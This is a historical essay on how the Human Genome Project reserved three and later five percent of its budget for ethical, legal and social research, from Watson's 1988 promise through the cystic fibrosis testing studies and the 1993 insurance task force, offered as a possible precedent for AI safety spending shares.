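# The Human Genome Project's Ethics Set-Aside as a Model for AI Safety Spending Shares

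## The genome project and the idea of reserving a share of its budget

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, the roughly three billion chemical letters that make up a person's hereditary material. In the United States, the project also paid lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and doctors to study how genetic knowledge would affect people's insurance, jobs, privacy and family decisions. This field became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. James Watson, codiscoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the main US genome office, promised it part of his budget in 1988. The share began at three percent, and since 1993 federal law has required at least five percent.

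Some people now want AI developers, or the governments that fund AI research, to reserve a fixed share of their spending for safety, and the genome project is an obvious precedent. Its value as a precedent depends on what its ethics money produced, how much independence and influence the recipients had, and whether a publicly funded biology project is similar enough to AI development for the lesson to apply.

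### Aims, funders and cost

Two federal agencies paid for the American part of the project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the government's main funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy came to genetics by studying how radiation affects genes. Congress gave each agency a separate budget line for genome research from fiscal year 1988. Robert Cook-Deegan, in *The Human Genome Project* (1991), treats those lines as a pivotal event in the project's creation. They also mattered for the ethics money, because reserving a percentage requires a defined budget. The NIH office responsible for the work soon became the National Center for Human Genome Research and, in 1997, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), or the genome institute for short.

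The planners expected the project to take about 15 years and cost about $3 billion. NHGRI (2003) announced its completion on April 14, 2003, more than two years early. The sequence then covered 92 percent of the genome and had fewer than 400 gaps, according to NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*; another consortium filled the gaps in 2022. Twenty universities and research centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing.

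The well-known $3 billion figure was a projection, and it covered much more than sequencing: studies of disease, work on mice, flies and yeast, new instruments, computing, and the ELSI research itself. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, of which NIH supplied some $2.7 billion. The combined budget rose from $86.7 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, so any fixed percentage of it would have grown about fivefold.

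### Why people feared the results

Most of the worry was about what insurers, employers and governments might do with genetic information. Americans had past examples to draw on.

The oldest precedent was eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. According to the historian Alexandra Minna Stern (2021), 32 states passed laws between 1907 and 1937 that allowed officials to sterilize people they judged unfit, and about 60,000 people were sterilized under such laws before the practice ended in the 1970s. Disability was the central justification in all of those states. California sterilized the most people, and Stern found more than 20,000 patient records and forms there from 1919 to 1952. In Europe, eugenic ideas helped to inspire the Holocaust. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan,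 Lee and Cho, 2022) argues that, given this history, the project's architects could not ignore the prospect that genetic information would bring stigma, or that its use in decisions about having children would change the make-up of society.

Sickle cell screening was a more recent example and a closer guide to what genetic tests might do. Sickle cell anaemia is an inherited blood disease that in the United States mostly affects people of African descent. NHGRI's *Genetic Screening and Discrimination* explains that a person must inherit two copies of the altered gene to develop it. Someone with one copy is a carrier, who does not have the disease but can pass the gene on. In the early 1970s about a dozen states required Black people, usually schoolchildren or couples who wanted a marriage licence, to be tested for carrier status, according to Philip Reilly's *Advantages Of Genetic Testing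 Outweigh Arguments Against Widespread Screening*. The laws made little or no provision for counselling or for keeping results private. One New York law applied to everyone "not of the Caucasian, Indian, or Oriental races", according to *Medical Mistrust and the Historic Role of Sickle Cell Testing*, an article from the American research-ethics association PRIM&R. Carriers lost access to health and life insurance, to jobs and to the armed forces.

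A history of the episode on NHGRI's website lists public health agencies, physicians and African-American activists among the supporters of mandatory screening. The supporters had a working test for a disease that had no cure, but they had no plan for what would happen to a healthy child after a positive result.

Genome research looked likely to reproduce that situation many times, because finding a gene is much easier than treating the disease it causes. Any two people differ at very roughly three million points in their DNA. If relatives who have a disease also tend to share one of these differences, called a marker, the gene responsible probably lies close to it on the same chromosome. The marker can therefore show which family members have probably inherited the disease before anyone has isolated the gene or knows what it does. In 1983, researchers used this method to locate the gene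 for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. Cook-Deegan reported that after seven years of intensive work, researchers had still not isolated the gene, and there was no treatment. A healthy twenty-year-old could learn that they would probably develop the disease, but medicine could not prevent or treat it. Geneticists then knew of more than 4,000 inherited disorders, and the genome project would speed up the search for the genes behind all of them.

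An insurer who can predict that an applicant will fall ill can refuse cover or charge more. Many Americans get their health insurance through their jobs, so employers have a similar reason to avoid hiring such people. In the project's early years, the health lawyer Larry Gostin found that few employers or insurers were using genetic tests yet, but he thought the rising cost of employee benefits gave them strong incentives to start. The fear was therefore mostly about the future, though the earlier treatment of sickle cell carriers gave it some basis. In Congress, Representative David Obey asked about discrimination by insurers and employers, while Senator Orrin Hatch worried that more prenatal diagnosis would mean more abortions.

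### Commissions, a safety committee and a deadlock

Until then, the federal government had usually responded to such questions in biology by appointing a group of experts for a few years and asking for reports. The best known in genetics was the President's Commission, a panel on ethical problems in medicine and research that worked from January 1980 to March 1983. It had 11 members, a staff of about 20 and no parent department. It also had what the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) calls "action-forcing power", which meant that a federal agency receiving one of its recommendations had to publish it and then, within a fixed time, either adopt it or explain why not. The commission seldom used this power. It preferred consensus reports with few specific recommendations, according to *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology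 Assessment.

In July 1980, Jewish, Catholic and Protestant associations wrote to President Carter that no government body was exercising adequate oversight of genetic engineering. The President's Commission responded with *Splicing Life* (1982), its main report on genetics. The commission found popular fears, such as that of Frankenstein's monster, exaggerated. It thought that most planned uses of gene splicing in patients resembled ordinary medicine, but asked for especially close scrutiny of changes that a patient's children would inherit. According to the policy consultant Kathi Hanna (1995), this distinction between ordinary treatment and inherited changes calmed a potentially explosive debate and headed off legislation then under consideration.

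The commission also wanted a broader successor to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which oversaw gene splicing at the time. NIH had created the committee in 1975, when molecular biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them had called a halt to certain experiments until a meeting at Asilomar, California, could agree on precautions, and the committee grew out of that meeting. Its first concern was laboratory safety, and it had no mandate to follow how genetic information was used outside the laboratory, for instance in screening programmes. The commission wanted the new body to consider the intended uses of gene splicing as well as accidents, and to be independent of NIH, which would have a real or perceived conflict of interest as the main sponsor of the research.

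Only the first half of this advice was followed. The committee agreed in April 1983 to take up the social side of gene therapy, and a working group drafted the questions that researchers would have to answer before trying it on patients. But the committee kept reporting to the director of NIH, and still did when the Institute of Medicine described it in 1995. The objection is at least as strong for the ELSI money, because the genome institute would choose and pay the people who studied the consequences of its own project.

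Genetic testing had no such committee to take it up. The President's Commission published a report on screening and counselling in 1983. By Hanna's account, the report identified the right issues but then received little attention for eight years, until the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene revived interest in the subject.

In 1985 Congress tried to set up a permanent successor. It created a Biomedical Ethics Board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and told it to appoint a committee of 14 advisers. Filling the board took nearly a year, and choosing the advisers took another 30 months. At one stage, A. J. Hostetler reported in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* that the members had settled on a dozen experts but could not agree on the two seats for ordinary citizens because of abortion. The committee first met in September 1988, less than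 a week before its authority was due to run out, and Congress granted an extension. After a second meeting, in February 1989, the senators on the board deadlocked along the same lines over who should be chairman. Work stopped because Congress had made the committee's money conditional on filling the vacant posts. The committee had produced no reports when its mandate lapsed in September 1990.

The committee had been due to study human genetic engineering, among other topics. LeRoy Walters, who chaired the NIH group on gene therapy, told it in 1989 that 17 reports on gene therapy already existed and that nobody needed another. He said the unresolved problems were in genetic testing, which could lead to stigma and discrimination. So the one national body with a mandate to examine those problems was falling apart just as Watson's office was getting started.

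### What a set-aside is, and what it is a share of

Watson's answer was a set-aside, which is part of a budget reserved in advance for one purpose, in this case a fixed percentage. According to the Institute of Medicine, this was apparently the first time anyone had devoted part of a science budget specifically to the ethical, legal and social effects of the science. In its view, society had previously let each technology develop and spread, and dealt with the dilemmas largely afterward.

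A set-aside has some practical advantages over a commission. The money can be spent without a board of politicians first agreeing on members, and the set-aside lasts as long as the budget it comes from and grows automatically with it. Five percent of NIH's genome funding would have been about $3 million in 1990 and almost $19 million in 2003. But an ethics programme funded this way also shrinks when the science budget does. And although a set-aside guarantees that research will take place, it does not itself require any official to respond to the findings.

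Most of the ELSI money went to extramural grants, which fund researchers outside the agency, usually after other experts have reviewed their applications. The alternative is to spend money on the agency's own laboratories and staff.

The percentage can be a target, a ceiling or a floor. A floor is a minimum that the spender may exceed, and the 1993 law set one with the words "not less than 5 percent". The base is the sum from which the percentage is taken, and the choice of base can matter as much as the percentage.

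A hypothetical agency receives $100 million from Congress for the year and spends $10 million on administration, $20 million on its own laboratories and $70 million on extramural grants.

| Base | Size of base | Five percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole appropriation | $100 million | $5.0 million |
| All research, inside and outside the agency | $90 million | $4.5 million |
| Extramural grants only | $70 million | $3.5 million |

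An agency that uses the narrowest base spends $1.5 million less on ethics than one that uses the widest, and both can truthfully report five percent. The first spends 3.5 percent of its whole appropriation. Moving money between categories can also reduce ethics spending. If ethics receives five percent of grants, shifting $10 million from grants to the agency's own laboratories cuts ethics funding by $500,000 without changing the total budget.

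Official descriptions differ on which budget the genome share is a percentage of. The Department of Energy uses the two programmes' total annual budgets, and the Office of Technology Assessment likewise refers to each year's appropriations for the genome project. NHGRI's fact sheet gives the requirement as at least five percent of its "research budget", which corresponds to the second row of the invented agency's table.

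## 1988 to 1990: how three percent was promised, and why

Watson's original promise was looser than any of these official descriptions. He committed part of the budget to research on the project's ethical, legal and social side while answering a reporter's question at the press conference that introduced him as head of NIH's new genome office. Eric Juengst, the ELSI Program's first permanent director, calls the decision unilateral in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, an article from the mid-1990s that went online in 2009. Cook-Deegan likewise writes in *A New Social Contract*, a chapter of his book *The Gene Wars* (1994), that Watson made the decision without conferring with anyone else at NIH, and that it was one of his first acts there.

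By Hanna's account, Watson told the reporters that dilemmas about DNA privacy already existed, whether or not the project went ahead. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said. He also complained that people feared genetic knowledge "instead of seeing it as an opportunity".

In its first year, the set-aside was only a promise, because Watson did not yet control the genome budget. NIH had hired him for one day a week, and he still ran Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. His office could coordinate genome research but not fund it, because another part of NIH held the money. According to the *Chronology* in Cook-Deegan's book, the office gained the authority to spend in October 1989, when it became the National Center for Human Genome Research.

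### The date and the figure

The evidence favours Monday, September 26, 1988, as the date of the press conference, though most accounts place it in October and Juengst gives October 1. Hanna's text has October, but her list of references dates NIH's videotape of the event to September 26. *Wyngaarden Opens Up Search For NCI Director* (1988), published in The Cancer Letter on September 30, already reported that Watson had accepted the post, though it did not mention an ethics budget. October 1 was a Saturday, an odd day for a government press conference, and the confusion probably arose because Watson officially took office that day. The catalogue entry for Watson's *Announcement* (1988), the file on the event among his papers at Cold Spring Harbor, gives only the year.

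Three percent is the better-supported figure for what Watson promised in 1988, though the sources differ. Cook-Deegan gives "3 percent or so", citing a *New York Times* article of October 4, 1988, eight days after the event. Juengst gives "3 to 5 percent", but he was writing after the share had risen to five and may have read the later figure back into the promise. Alternatively, Watson may have mentioned a range and the newspaper reported only the lower end. Dolan and colleagues describe a share of three percent with a planned rise to five within three years, which fits either explanation. Watson himself remembered three percent when the Daily Bruin (2000), UCLA's student newspaper, quoted him.

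There is no known calculation behind the three percent figure. Neither Cook-Deegan nor Hanna mentions an estimate of how much research the subject needed, how many scholars could do it, or what similar work had cost. In a panel discussion recorded by NHGRI (2014), Cook-Deegan asked Watson what had happened behind the scenes between March 1988, when NIH was looking for someone to run the project, and his arrival. "Not much, I think," Watson answered. He was talking about preparations in general, but his answer hardly suggests that NIH had a costed plan for ethics.

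NIH fixed the size of the programme before it knew what the programme would study. Its first call for grant applications, in March 1989, asked applicants to say which questions in ethics and law needed attention, what they could learn from precedents, and how to involve the public. Bettie Graham, who was managing the grants until NIH could hire a permanent administrator, admitted that the office had "very little experience in the area".

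Three percent of NIH's 1990 genome budget was about $1.8 million, and three percent of the whole $3 billion plan would have been $90 million over 15 years. These sums were large for bioethics but small for the project, which may be the only reason the figure was chosen. Three percent was a round number that a new director could afford to offer, so it is not a guide to how much research on consequences a new technology needs.

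### Warnings before the promise

Everyone planning the project was familiar with its ethical and social issues. Two reports published in early 1988 had discussed them while making the case for a national genome programme. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, released the first in February. Watson had helped to organize and fund the committee that wrote it, and served on it. The Office of Technology Assessment published the second, *Mapping Our Genes*, in April. Cook-Deegan directed the study, and LeRoy Walters, the ethicist who chaired NIH's group on gene therapy, chaired its advisory panel. Watson testified at the hearing where a House committee chairman released the report.

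Scientists abroad were discussing the same idea. In April 1988 a group that included Watson founded the Human Genome Organization to coordinate the work of different countries. That September, The Cancer Letter listed the organization's plans, which included public debate and guidelines on the project's ethical, social, legal and commercial implications.

Members of Congress had been asking questions in private for two years. In 1986 Edwin Froelich, a physician who advised Senator Orrin Hatch, called in Charles DeLisi, the official behind the Department of Energy's genome plans, and pressed him on the senator's worry about prenatal diagnosis and abortion. When Froelich heard in 1987 that NIH was interested too, he telephoned Ruth Kirschstein, who ran the NIH institute most involved in the planning. She and the gene therapy researcher W. French Anderson went to Capitol Hill to reassure him.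 Froelich warned that the human genetics programme would be in jeopardy unless it explicitly addressed ethical issues. In June 1988 Senator Barbara Mikulski told Cook-Deegan that she feared "go-go" science would run far ahead of prudent policy.

Some pressure also came from inside NIH. John Fletcher, head of bioethics at its research hospital, wrote to Kirschstein in August 1986 that the agency should not appear to be driven by a "technological imperative". He asked whether it cared as much about preparing society for the new knowledge as about obtaining it, and he wanted the planners to have a way of examining the issues.

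Cook-Deegan, who took part in some of these conversations, says they mostly happened out of public sight and had little to do with the agencies' planning until late 1989. He doesn't report any senator demanding an ethics budget from Watson before the press conference. But Watson had been lobbying Congress since at least May 1987, when he asked members of the appropriations committees for $30 million for genome research at NIH, so he was probably aware of the mood there.

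### Senator Gore and the Department of Energy

By autumn 1989, Watson's office had an advisory group on ethics and was inviting applications for grants. The Department of Energy had made no such commitment, and did so only after a senator intervened.

As a House member, Al Gore had held well-publicized hearings on gene therapy and on genetic testing at work. A bill he introduced in 1983 led to a congressional bioethics board. The board fell apart in a dispute over abortion, and Gore was one of the senators involved. In March 1989 he and Senator Gordon Humphrey had a shouting match about who had promised what. The board's advisory committee shut down at the end of September. On November 9, Gore chaired the first congressional hearing devoted specifically to the social implications of the genome project.

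According to Cook-Deegan, Watson saw where Gore's questions were likely to lead and featured the ELSI plans prominently in his opening statement. The next witness was Robert Wood, acting head of the Energy Department office that ran its genome programme. While Wood was reading his prepared text, Gore pushed his microphone aside and asked his staff whether the department had matched NIH's money, then interrupted Wood to ask him the same question. Wood began to explain that NIH would address the ethical and legal issues, although his department was quite concerned about them.

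Gore wanted the department to set money aside, which he told its witness would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". According to Dolan and colleagues, who quote the exchange, he was asking for a joint plan with a "comparable commitment of money", not a duplicate of NIH's programme. He warned that the matter would come up at future hearings, and Senator John Kerry supported him.

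When the two agencies' joint advisory committee met at NIH on December 5, Ben Barnhart, who directed the department's genome work, was still not certain that the department would pay for ethics directly. Watson told him, "If you don't, Congress will chop your head off." Three scientists who led genome programmes at the department's laboratories sided with Watson, and Energy Secretary James Watkins was also interested. The department agreed to co-sponsor the advisory group, which became the joint Working Group, and began its own ELSI programme with three percent of its genome budget, roughly $800,000 in 1990.

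The department might have funded bioethics research earlier, without pressure from Gore. DeLisi had intended to do so and discussed it with Walters in 1987, well before NIH showed any interest. But he then left the department, and nobody took up the plan for two years. It took Senator Gore's public request for a sum of money, and the threat that he would ask again, to create a programme that didn't depend on one official.

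Cook-Deegan thinks the hearing also secured NIH's own programme, because it turned Watson's personal idea into something Congress clearly wanted. In April 1990 the agencies published their first joint five-year plan, which committed them to identifying the main ethical, legal and social issues and developing policy options. The law still did not require the percentage, but both agencies had to ask Congress for their genome money every year.

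### Why Watson did it

Cook-Deegan grants that Watson may have wanted to protect the project but also credits him with a long-standing interest in the subject. His best evidence dates from January 1971, when there was no genome budget to defend. Biologists were learning to manipulate embryos, and people feared that human cloning would come next. Watson told a House committee that trying to stop the research for that reason would probably look irresponsible. He also called for "very important committees" to keep the public informed, because whether to use the techniques on people was "a decision not for scientists at all". Few eminent researchers then wanted outsiders involved. When Senator Walter Mondale looked for famous scientists who would support a national bioethics commission, he found only a handful, and he chose to quote Watson.

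Some of Watson's appointments also suggest that he meant it. Nancy Wexler, who chaired the advisory group, was a psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's disease, and she was at risk of it herself. She had helped lead the search for the gene and knew what a test without a treatment would mean for a family. Her selection is only moderately good evidence, since Watson and his colleagues first wanted her as an adviser on human genetics and gave her the ethics group later. The choice of Jonathan Beckwith is better evidence, because a director who wanted a compliant committee would probably not have asked for him. Beckwith, a molecular biologist at Harvard Medical School, had been a prominent opponent in the dispute over whether men with an extra Y chromosome were prone to crime, and he had doubts about the genome project itself. A member of the group told Hanna that Watson felt strongly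 that Beckwith should join.

The member was Cook-Deegan, who was also Hanna's source for the view among Watson's close colleagues that Watson truly believed in the work. Cook-Deegan had worked for Watson in his office, and calls this an honour in the acknowledgments of his book. So two of Hanna's apparently separate pieces of evidence for Watson's sincerity come from one friendly witness. However, the 1971 testimony does not depend on Cook-Deegan's memory, and Beckwith did serve on the group.

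Other observers thought Watson funded the ethics programme to protect the genome project. Hanna, citing Juengst, reports that some of them saw the programme as at best an "unavoidable political tax", which a shrewd director was willing to pay so that the science could go ahead. Some credited him with heading off premature regulation. Cook-Deegan wrote in 1991 that fears about the handling of genetic information, along with distrust of powerful elites, could break up the consensus in favour of public funding. Watson's advice to Barnhart was about Congress, not the merits of ethics research. Recalling a quarrel over plant biotechnology on the NHGRI panel, he described himself as "just totally opposed to any regulation".

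Cook-Deegan argues against the idea that the programme was purely a scheme to protect the genome project, since it could easily have backfired. It paid social scientists to look for problems, and some of their findings were likely to embarrass genome scientists. This is a fair point, but it does not rule out self-interest, because a director might reasonably think that criticism he paid for would do less damage than a ban or a budget cut.

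In 1988 Watson said that the ethical problems "are with us now". But in May 2000 the Daily Bruin reported him as saying that one of the project's early difficulties had been having to discuss ethical problems that he thought did not exist. "Only now do I think we have an ethical problem," the paper quoted him as saying. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the one from 1988 is better evidence of what he thought then, since his memory may have shifted in the twelve years between them.

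Lori Andrews, a law professor, chaired the Working Group from 1995 and resigned in protest the next year. In her book *The Clone Age*, she quotes Watson as telling a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". By her account, he also said that if the group did do something, he wanted them to get it wrong, and that he had wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star who became a diplomat, in charge. The Center for Genetics and Society's *James Watson's Legacy* reprints the passage in a collection of his more notorious statements.

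The remark comes second-hand from Andrews, who had left the programme in anger, but her quarrel was with Watson's successor and she had no obvious reason to invent a story about Watson. The line about Shirley Temple Black sounds like a joke, and Watson may have been playing to his audience. His actions in office do not fit a plan for a harmless group that would only talk, since he wanted Beckwith in the group and pressed a second agency to join. In 1992 he told Congress that the ethics share might reach 10 percent within five years. If Andrews quoted him accurately, the remark shows that he could speak of the programme with contempt, but it is weak evidence of what he intended when he founded it.

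Watson probably thought public discussion of genetics was worthwhile and also expected it to make restrictions on research less likely. Both beliefs appear in his 1971 testimony, without obvious conflict. But until Gore intervened, the set-aside depended on Watson continuing to hold both.

### The first objections

The promise surprised many scientists, who were already arguing about money, and some resented it as a loss to research. During 1990 Martin Rechsteiner of the University of Utah ran a letter-writing campaign against the genome project, Michael Syvanen of the University of California, Davis, organized a similar one by computer, and a group of Harvard microbiologists published a letter opposing it in *Science*. These critics opposed the whole project, not just the ethics spending, but their opposition made it awkward for its director to give three percent to philosophers and lawyers.

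Watson had answered the complaint in a talk in 1988. He thought it "completely correct" to go after gene maps and DNA sequences as fast as possible. But he said scientists also had to be candid about how people might abuse the results, and to suggest laws against such abuse, because "we certainly don't want to mislead Congress". He was defending honesty toward the people paying for the project, and he treated the ethics money as one of the costs of going fast. He offered nothing to people who thought the project should go more slowly.

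Scholars of ethics and social science had different worries. Judith Swazey wrote in 1992 that people in these fields had seldom had so much money, and she expected it to produce some useful findings. But she worried that scientists and doctors would regard the research as one of the "politically necessary but basically irrelevant appendages" to the real work, which would greatly reduce its significance, however good it was.

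Thomas Murray, a bioethicist and member of the Working Group, feared that the public would expect too much of it. He found it ludicrous to think that a handful of scholars and clinicians could foresee and manage every moral problem the project might raise, and the researchers on its grants could not do so either. The group had no regulatory power and no standing to speak for the public. Its experts could clarify the issues, he wrote, but lacked the "moral and political authority" to decide what should happen. The danger was that citizens and officials would assume someone was taking care of the problem and become less vigilant. A percentage makes this more likely, because it is easy to announce and sounds like a safeguard.

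Cook-Deegan, who supported the programme, noticed that the money was also changing bioethics. Few other funds were available, so many bioethics centres added work on genetics, and the field's attention shifted toward the genome project. "Where cash went, ethics followed," he wrote. He did not accuse anyone of softening their conclusions for a grant, but a funder can decide what a small field works on without interfering with its findings.

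The choice of questions could also be criticised, because none of the five in NIH's first call for applications was about whether the project should go ahead, or how quickly. But in hearings on the 1991 budget, Representative David Obey told Watson that it might be best to delay genome research until the prospects for protecting genetic information were better. Congress did not delay the research, but Obey put language into his committee's report on the budget bill that required a programme to devise policy options against harmful uses of genetic tests. The five-year plan had already promised policy options, but the Working Group's members were still debating how far they should go into policy. Cook-Deegan, who wanted a more active group, thought Obey's language decided the debate in his favour.

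## 1990 to 1995: what the first grants and the advisory group did

Obey's language gave the Working Group a policy job, but the group controlled no grant money and had no research staff. Nancy Wexler, its chair, also sat on the genome institute's advisory committee, but Hanna describes the other six members as temporary consultants who served at the pleasure of the institute's director. Eric Juengst, who headed the ELSI Program in these years, notes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that under the federal law on advisory committees, the group did not exist between meetings. Legally, NIH convened a new group for each meeting.

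The research money belonged to the ELSI Program, which followed NIH's ordinary grant procedures. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who both later worked as directors of the programme, write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the division of responsibility between the programme and the Working Group was poorly defined.

### From a topic to a grant

The Working Group had most influence at the beginning of the process, when it chose the topics. The ELSI Working Group's *Report of the Working Group on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues* (1989) lists nine:

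- fairness in the use of genetic information by insurers, employers, courts, schools, adoption agencies and the armed forces
- the effect on people of learning about their own genes, including stigma and changes in self-image
- privacy, including who owns and controls genetic information
- genetic counselling, including counselling for diseases that have no treatment
- decisions about having children
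- the arrival of genetics in ordinary medical practice
- past misuse of genetics, such as eugenics and the problems of sickle cell screening
- commercial questions, including patents and access to data
- philosophical questions, such as free will and the meaning of "genetic disease"

NIH put these topics into a revised call for applications in 1990. Researchers designed and submitted their own projects. NIH's Division of Research Grants assigned each application to a panel of outside reviewers, who might include philosophers, theologians, lawyers, psychologists, genetic counsellors and geneticists. NIH staff chose a different set of reviewers for each ELSI proposal, whereas other fields had standing panels. The National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research, which advised the genome institute, then reviewed each proposal again.

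NIH defended the changing panels by saying that the applications varied widely. Hanna thought this might be a valid reason but pointed out that changing the panels left nobody with an overall view of what the programme was funding. She found no evidence that the Working Group's members influenced the awards, although some worked on funded projects. According to Dolan and colleagues, the two agencies paid the group's expenses from their administrative budgets, so its meetings did not use grant money.

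In the first round, nearly $900,000 went to projects led by eight principal investigators. Hanna describes them as white men in universities and science policy institutions who had all published extensively on the subjects they proposed to study. The project titles were broad and similar, such as "Ethical and Legal Implications of Genetic Testing" and "Legal and Ethical Issues Raised by the Genome Project". This result is not surprising, because people with long publication lists write the strongest applications when a small field suddenly has money to compete for.

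The programme grew quickly after that. By September 1991 it had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences, and by 1993 it had paid out more than $10 million. For comparison, Juengst notes that a single genome scientist, Eric Lander, received the same amount that year.

In January 1991 NIH sent Congress the plan that Obey's committee had demanded. In *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Human Genome Research* (1991), William Raub, NIH's acting director, named three priorities: the privacy of genetic information, the safe introduction of new tests into medicine, and fairness in insurance and employment. He listed "policy options" for each, but most were existing laws, failed bills and professional standards that the programme intended to analyze over the next five years. Meanwhile, the Working Group had agreed, at Watson's urging, to take the initiative on some of these issues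 itself.

### Testing for carriers of cystic fibrosis

Cystic fibrosis was the obvious place to start. It is a fatal disease that damages the lungs and digestion and is most common among white people. It is inherited in the same way as sickle cell anaemia, so if both parents are carriers, each child has a one-in-four chance of having it.

Researchers identified the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and laboratories could soon test healthy people for carrier status. But the first tests looked only for the most common mutation and found about 70 percent of carriers. When both partners in a couple were carriers, the test would identify both only 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Many of the other couples would learn that one partner was a carrier and that the other had tested negative but might still be one. A test that finds 90 percent of carriers would identify both partners in 81 percent of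 these couples.

An NIH workshop in March 1990 recommended against routinely screening the population with cystic fibrosis tests. That September the Working Group invited 12 experts to discuss what else doctors needed to know. Trials had been slow to find a sponsor, and after the meeting the group asked the genome institute to take the lead in finding money for them. An October memo to Watson, included in the NIH (1990) papers on the workshop, described the introduction of this test as an important precedent for later ones because cystic fibrosis was comparatively common. Juengst told Hanna in an interview that Watson encouraged the group to go beyond surveying the issues and seek the funds.

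The result was an April 1991 call for applications on one practical question: how should clinics offer the cystic fibrosis test so that people understood the results and did not suffer psychological harm, stigma or discrimination? The ELSI Program usually let applicants choose any of nine broad topics. Three other parts of NIH joined the genome institute in the April call, according to *Studies of Testing, Counseling for Cystic Fibrosis Mutations* (1991), a notice in the project's newsletter, Human Genome News.

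Hanna reports that eight clinical research institutions received a total of $1 million in late 1991. Boyer and McEwen count seven studies. They may have counted different things, since some researchers held more than one award. Hoke's *Active and Recently Completed NIH ELSI Research Projects* lists two awards to David Asch of the University of Pennsylvania for one project on how much couples wanted to know about their risk, and another of his projects on screening decisions. NIH also required the teams to coordinate. Their leaders met as a consortium on November 1 and 2, 1991, and NIH's *Summary from the Planning Meeting of the Cystic Fibrosis Studies Consortium* (1991) shows that they began with common laboratory standards.

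Medical practice moved faster than the studies did. In August 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that carrier screening was quickly becoming part of ordinary genetic services and that Congress needed to do little about it. By early 1993 the price of the test had fallen dramatically, and it detected 90 to 95 percent of carriers. Before the results were in, Hanna expected the studies to help counsellors but contribute little to the policy debate, and she doubted that anyone in particular was waiting for them.

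She was right about the delay but wrong about who would want the test. The studies found little interest among people who were not expecting a child and much more among pregnant women. In April 1997 NIH held a consensus conference, at which an independent panel hears the evidence and writes a joint statement. NIH published the panel's statement, which recommended offering the test to people with a family history of the disease and to couples having or planning children, but not to the general population.

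Professional bodies for obstetricians and medical geneticists then turned this advice into guidelines, published in 2001. The geneticists' organization, ACMG, had to settle many details the panel had left open, such as which mutations a laboratory should look for and whether to test both partners together or one after the other. Boyer and McEwen call this the first time ELSI research directly informed medical policy.

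It had taken ten years from the call for applications, but the studies probably had some effect before they produced any results. In 1992 the American Society of Human Genetics told its members to be cautious about carrier testing until the studies were complete, which gave doctors a reason to wait. Hanna and Juengst both credit the project with changing research practice. Researchers had usually judged a new test by its accuracy, safety and medical usefulness, and now they also had to ask how it affected the people who took it. The National Cancer Institute soon joined the ELSI Program in funding a similar group of studies on tests for cancer risk.

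### The insurance task force

The Working Group addressed insurance through a committee instead of grants. Hanna dates this committee, the Task Force on Genetic Information and Insurance, to January 1991, while Human Genome News' *Insurance Task Force Makes Recommendations* (1993) gives May. Hanna is probably right about when it was created, because Raub's plan, dated January, refers to it as already established. The task force may have begun work in May.

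Murray and Beckwith, both members of the Working Group, led the task force. Its 15 members included several scholars, along with people from the life and health insurance associations, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, patient groups and an organization of state governments. One of the scholars, the law professor Alexander Capron, also held an ELSI grant to study what genome mapping would mean for insurance.

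The task force spent its first year gathering information. Human Genome News (1992) carried Murray's account of a December 1991 meeting, where industry speakers said that insurers were not yet using genetic tests to decide whom to cover or what to charge, but did use genetic information already in an applicant's file, such as a family history of disease. The speakers also admitted that underwriters, who assess applicants' risks, sometimes understood so little genetics that they turned down people who were unlikely to fall ill. Participants expected testing to become more attractive to insurers as it became cheaper and more accurate. They thought that if one company gained an advantage from it, others would be under pressure to follow.

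A state law against genetic discrimination by insurers would miss many workers. States regulate most insurance in the United States, but a federal law on employee benefits left them very little power over companies that paid their workers' medical bills directly. Experts at the meeting estimated that more than half of American companies did so.

The NIH-DOE ELSI Working Group's *Genetic Information and Health Insurance*, published on May 10, 1993, rejected the most obvious remedy, a law giving special protection to genetic information. The task force thought such a law would be hard to apply because medical records mix genetic information with other information. Even an ordinary family history contains a lot of it. Most common diseases also have both genetic and other causes, so the law would have to distinguish between two kinds of information that medicine was making steadily harder to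 tell apart.

The task force instead recommended that no information about anyone's past, present or future health should affect their access to health coverage or what they paid for it. It wanted everyone to have a programme of basic health services, whether or not they had a job or disclosed medical information. In the meantime, it said, insurers should consider a moratorium on using genetic tests to assess applicants. The recommendations covered only health insurance, and the task force warned against applying them uncritically to life or disability insurance.

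In effect, a committee set up to deal with genetic discrimination had called for a reform of the whole American health system. This irritated some of the scientists whose project was paying for the committee. Juengst quotes one as grumbling that if the group wanted to reform health care, it should "let Hillary pay for it", a reference to Hillary Clinton, who was then leading the White House task force on health reform.

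Juengst says that the White House task force received the insurance task force's report, that Wexler briefed Clinton on it between courses at an awards dinner, and that the administration put its specific recommendations into the 1993 health bill. He dates the submission to 1992, which cannot be right, because Clinton did not take office until January 1993. The report's influence on the bill is also hard to assess. The insurance task force wrote "in anticipation of fundamental reform" and referred to the president's plans, so it and the administration may have agreed without one persuading the other. Congress never passed the bill, and its 2008 law against genetic discrimination gave genetic information the special protection that the insurance task force had advised against.

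Hanna objected that the group had arrived late. The life and health insurance associations had already formed a joint task force of chief executives and issued their own recommendations. She could not imagine insurers, employers, unions and civil liberties groups deferring to a small committee with no clear authority when their own organizations had already taken a position.

### The Americans with Disabilities Act

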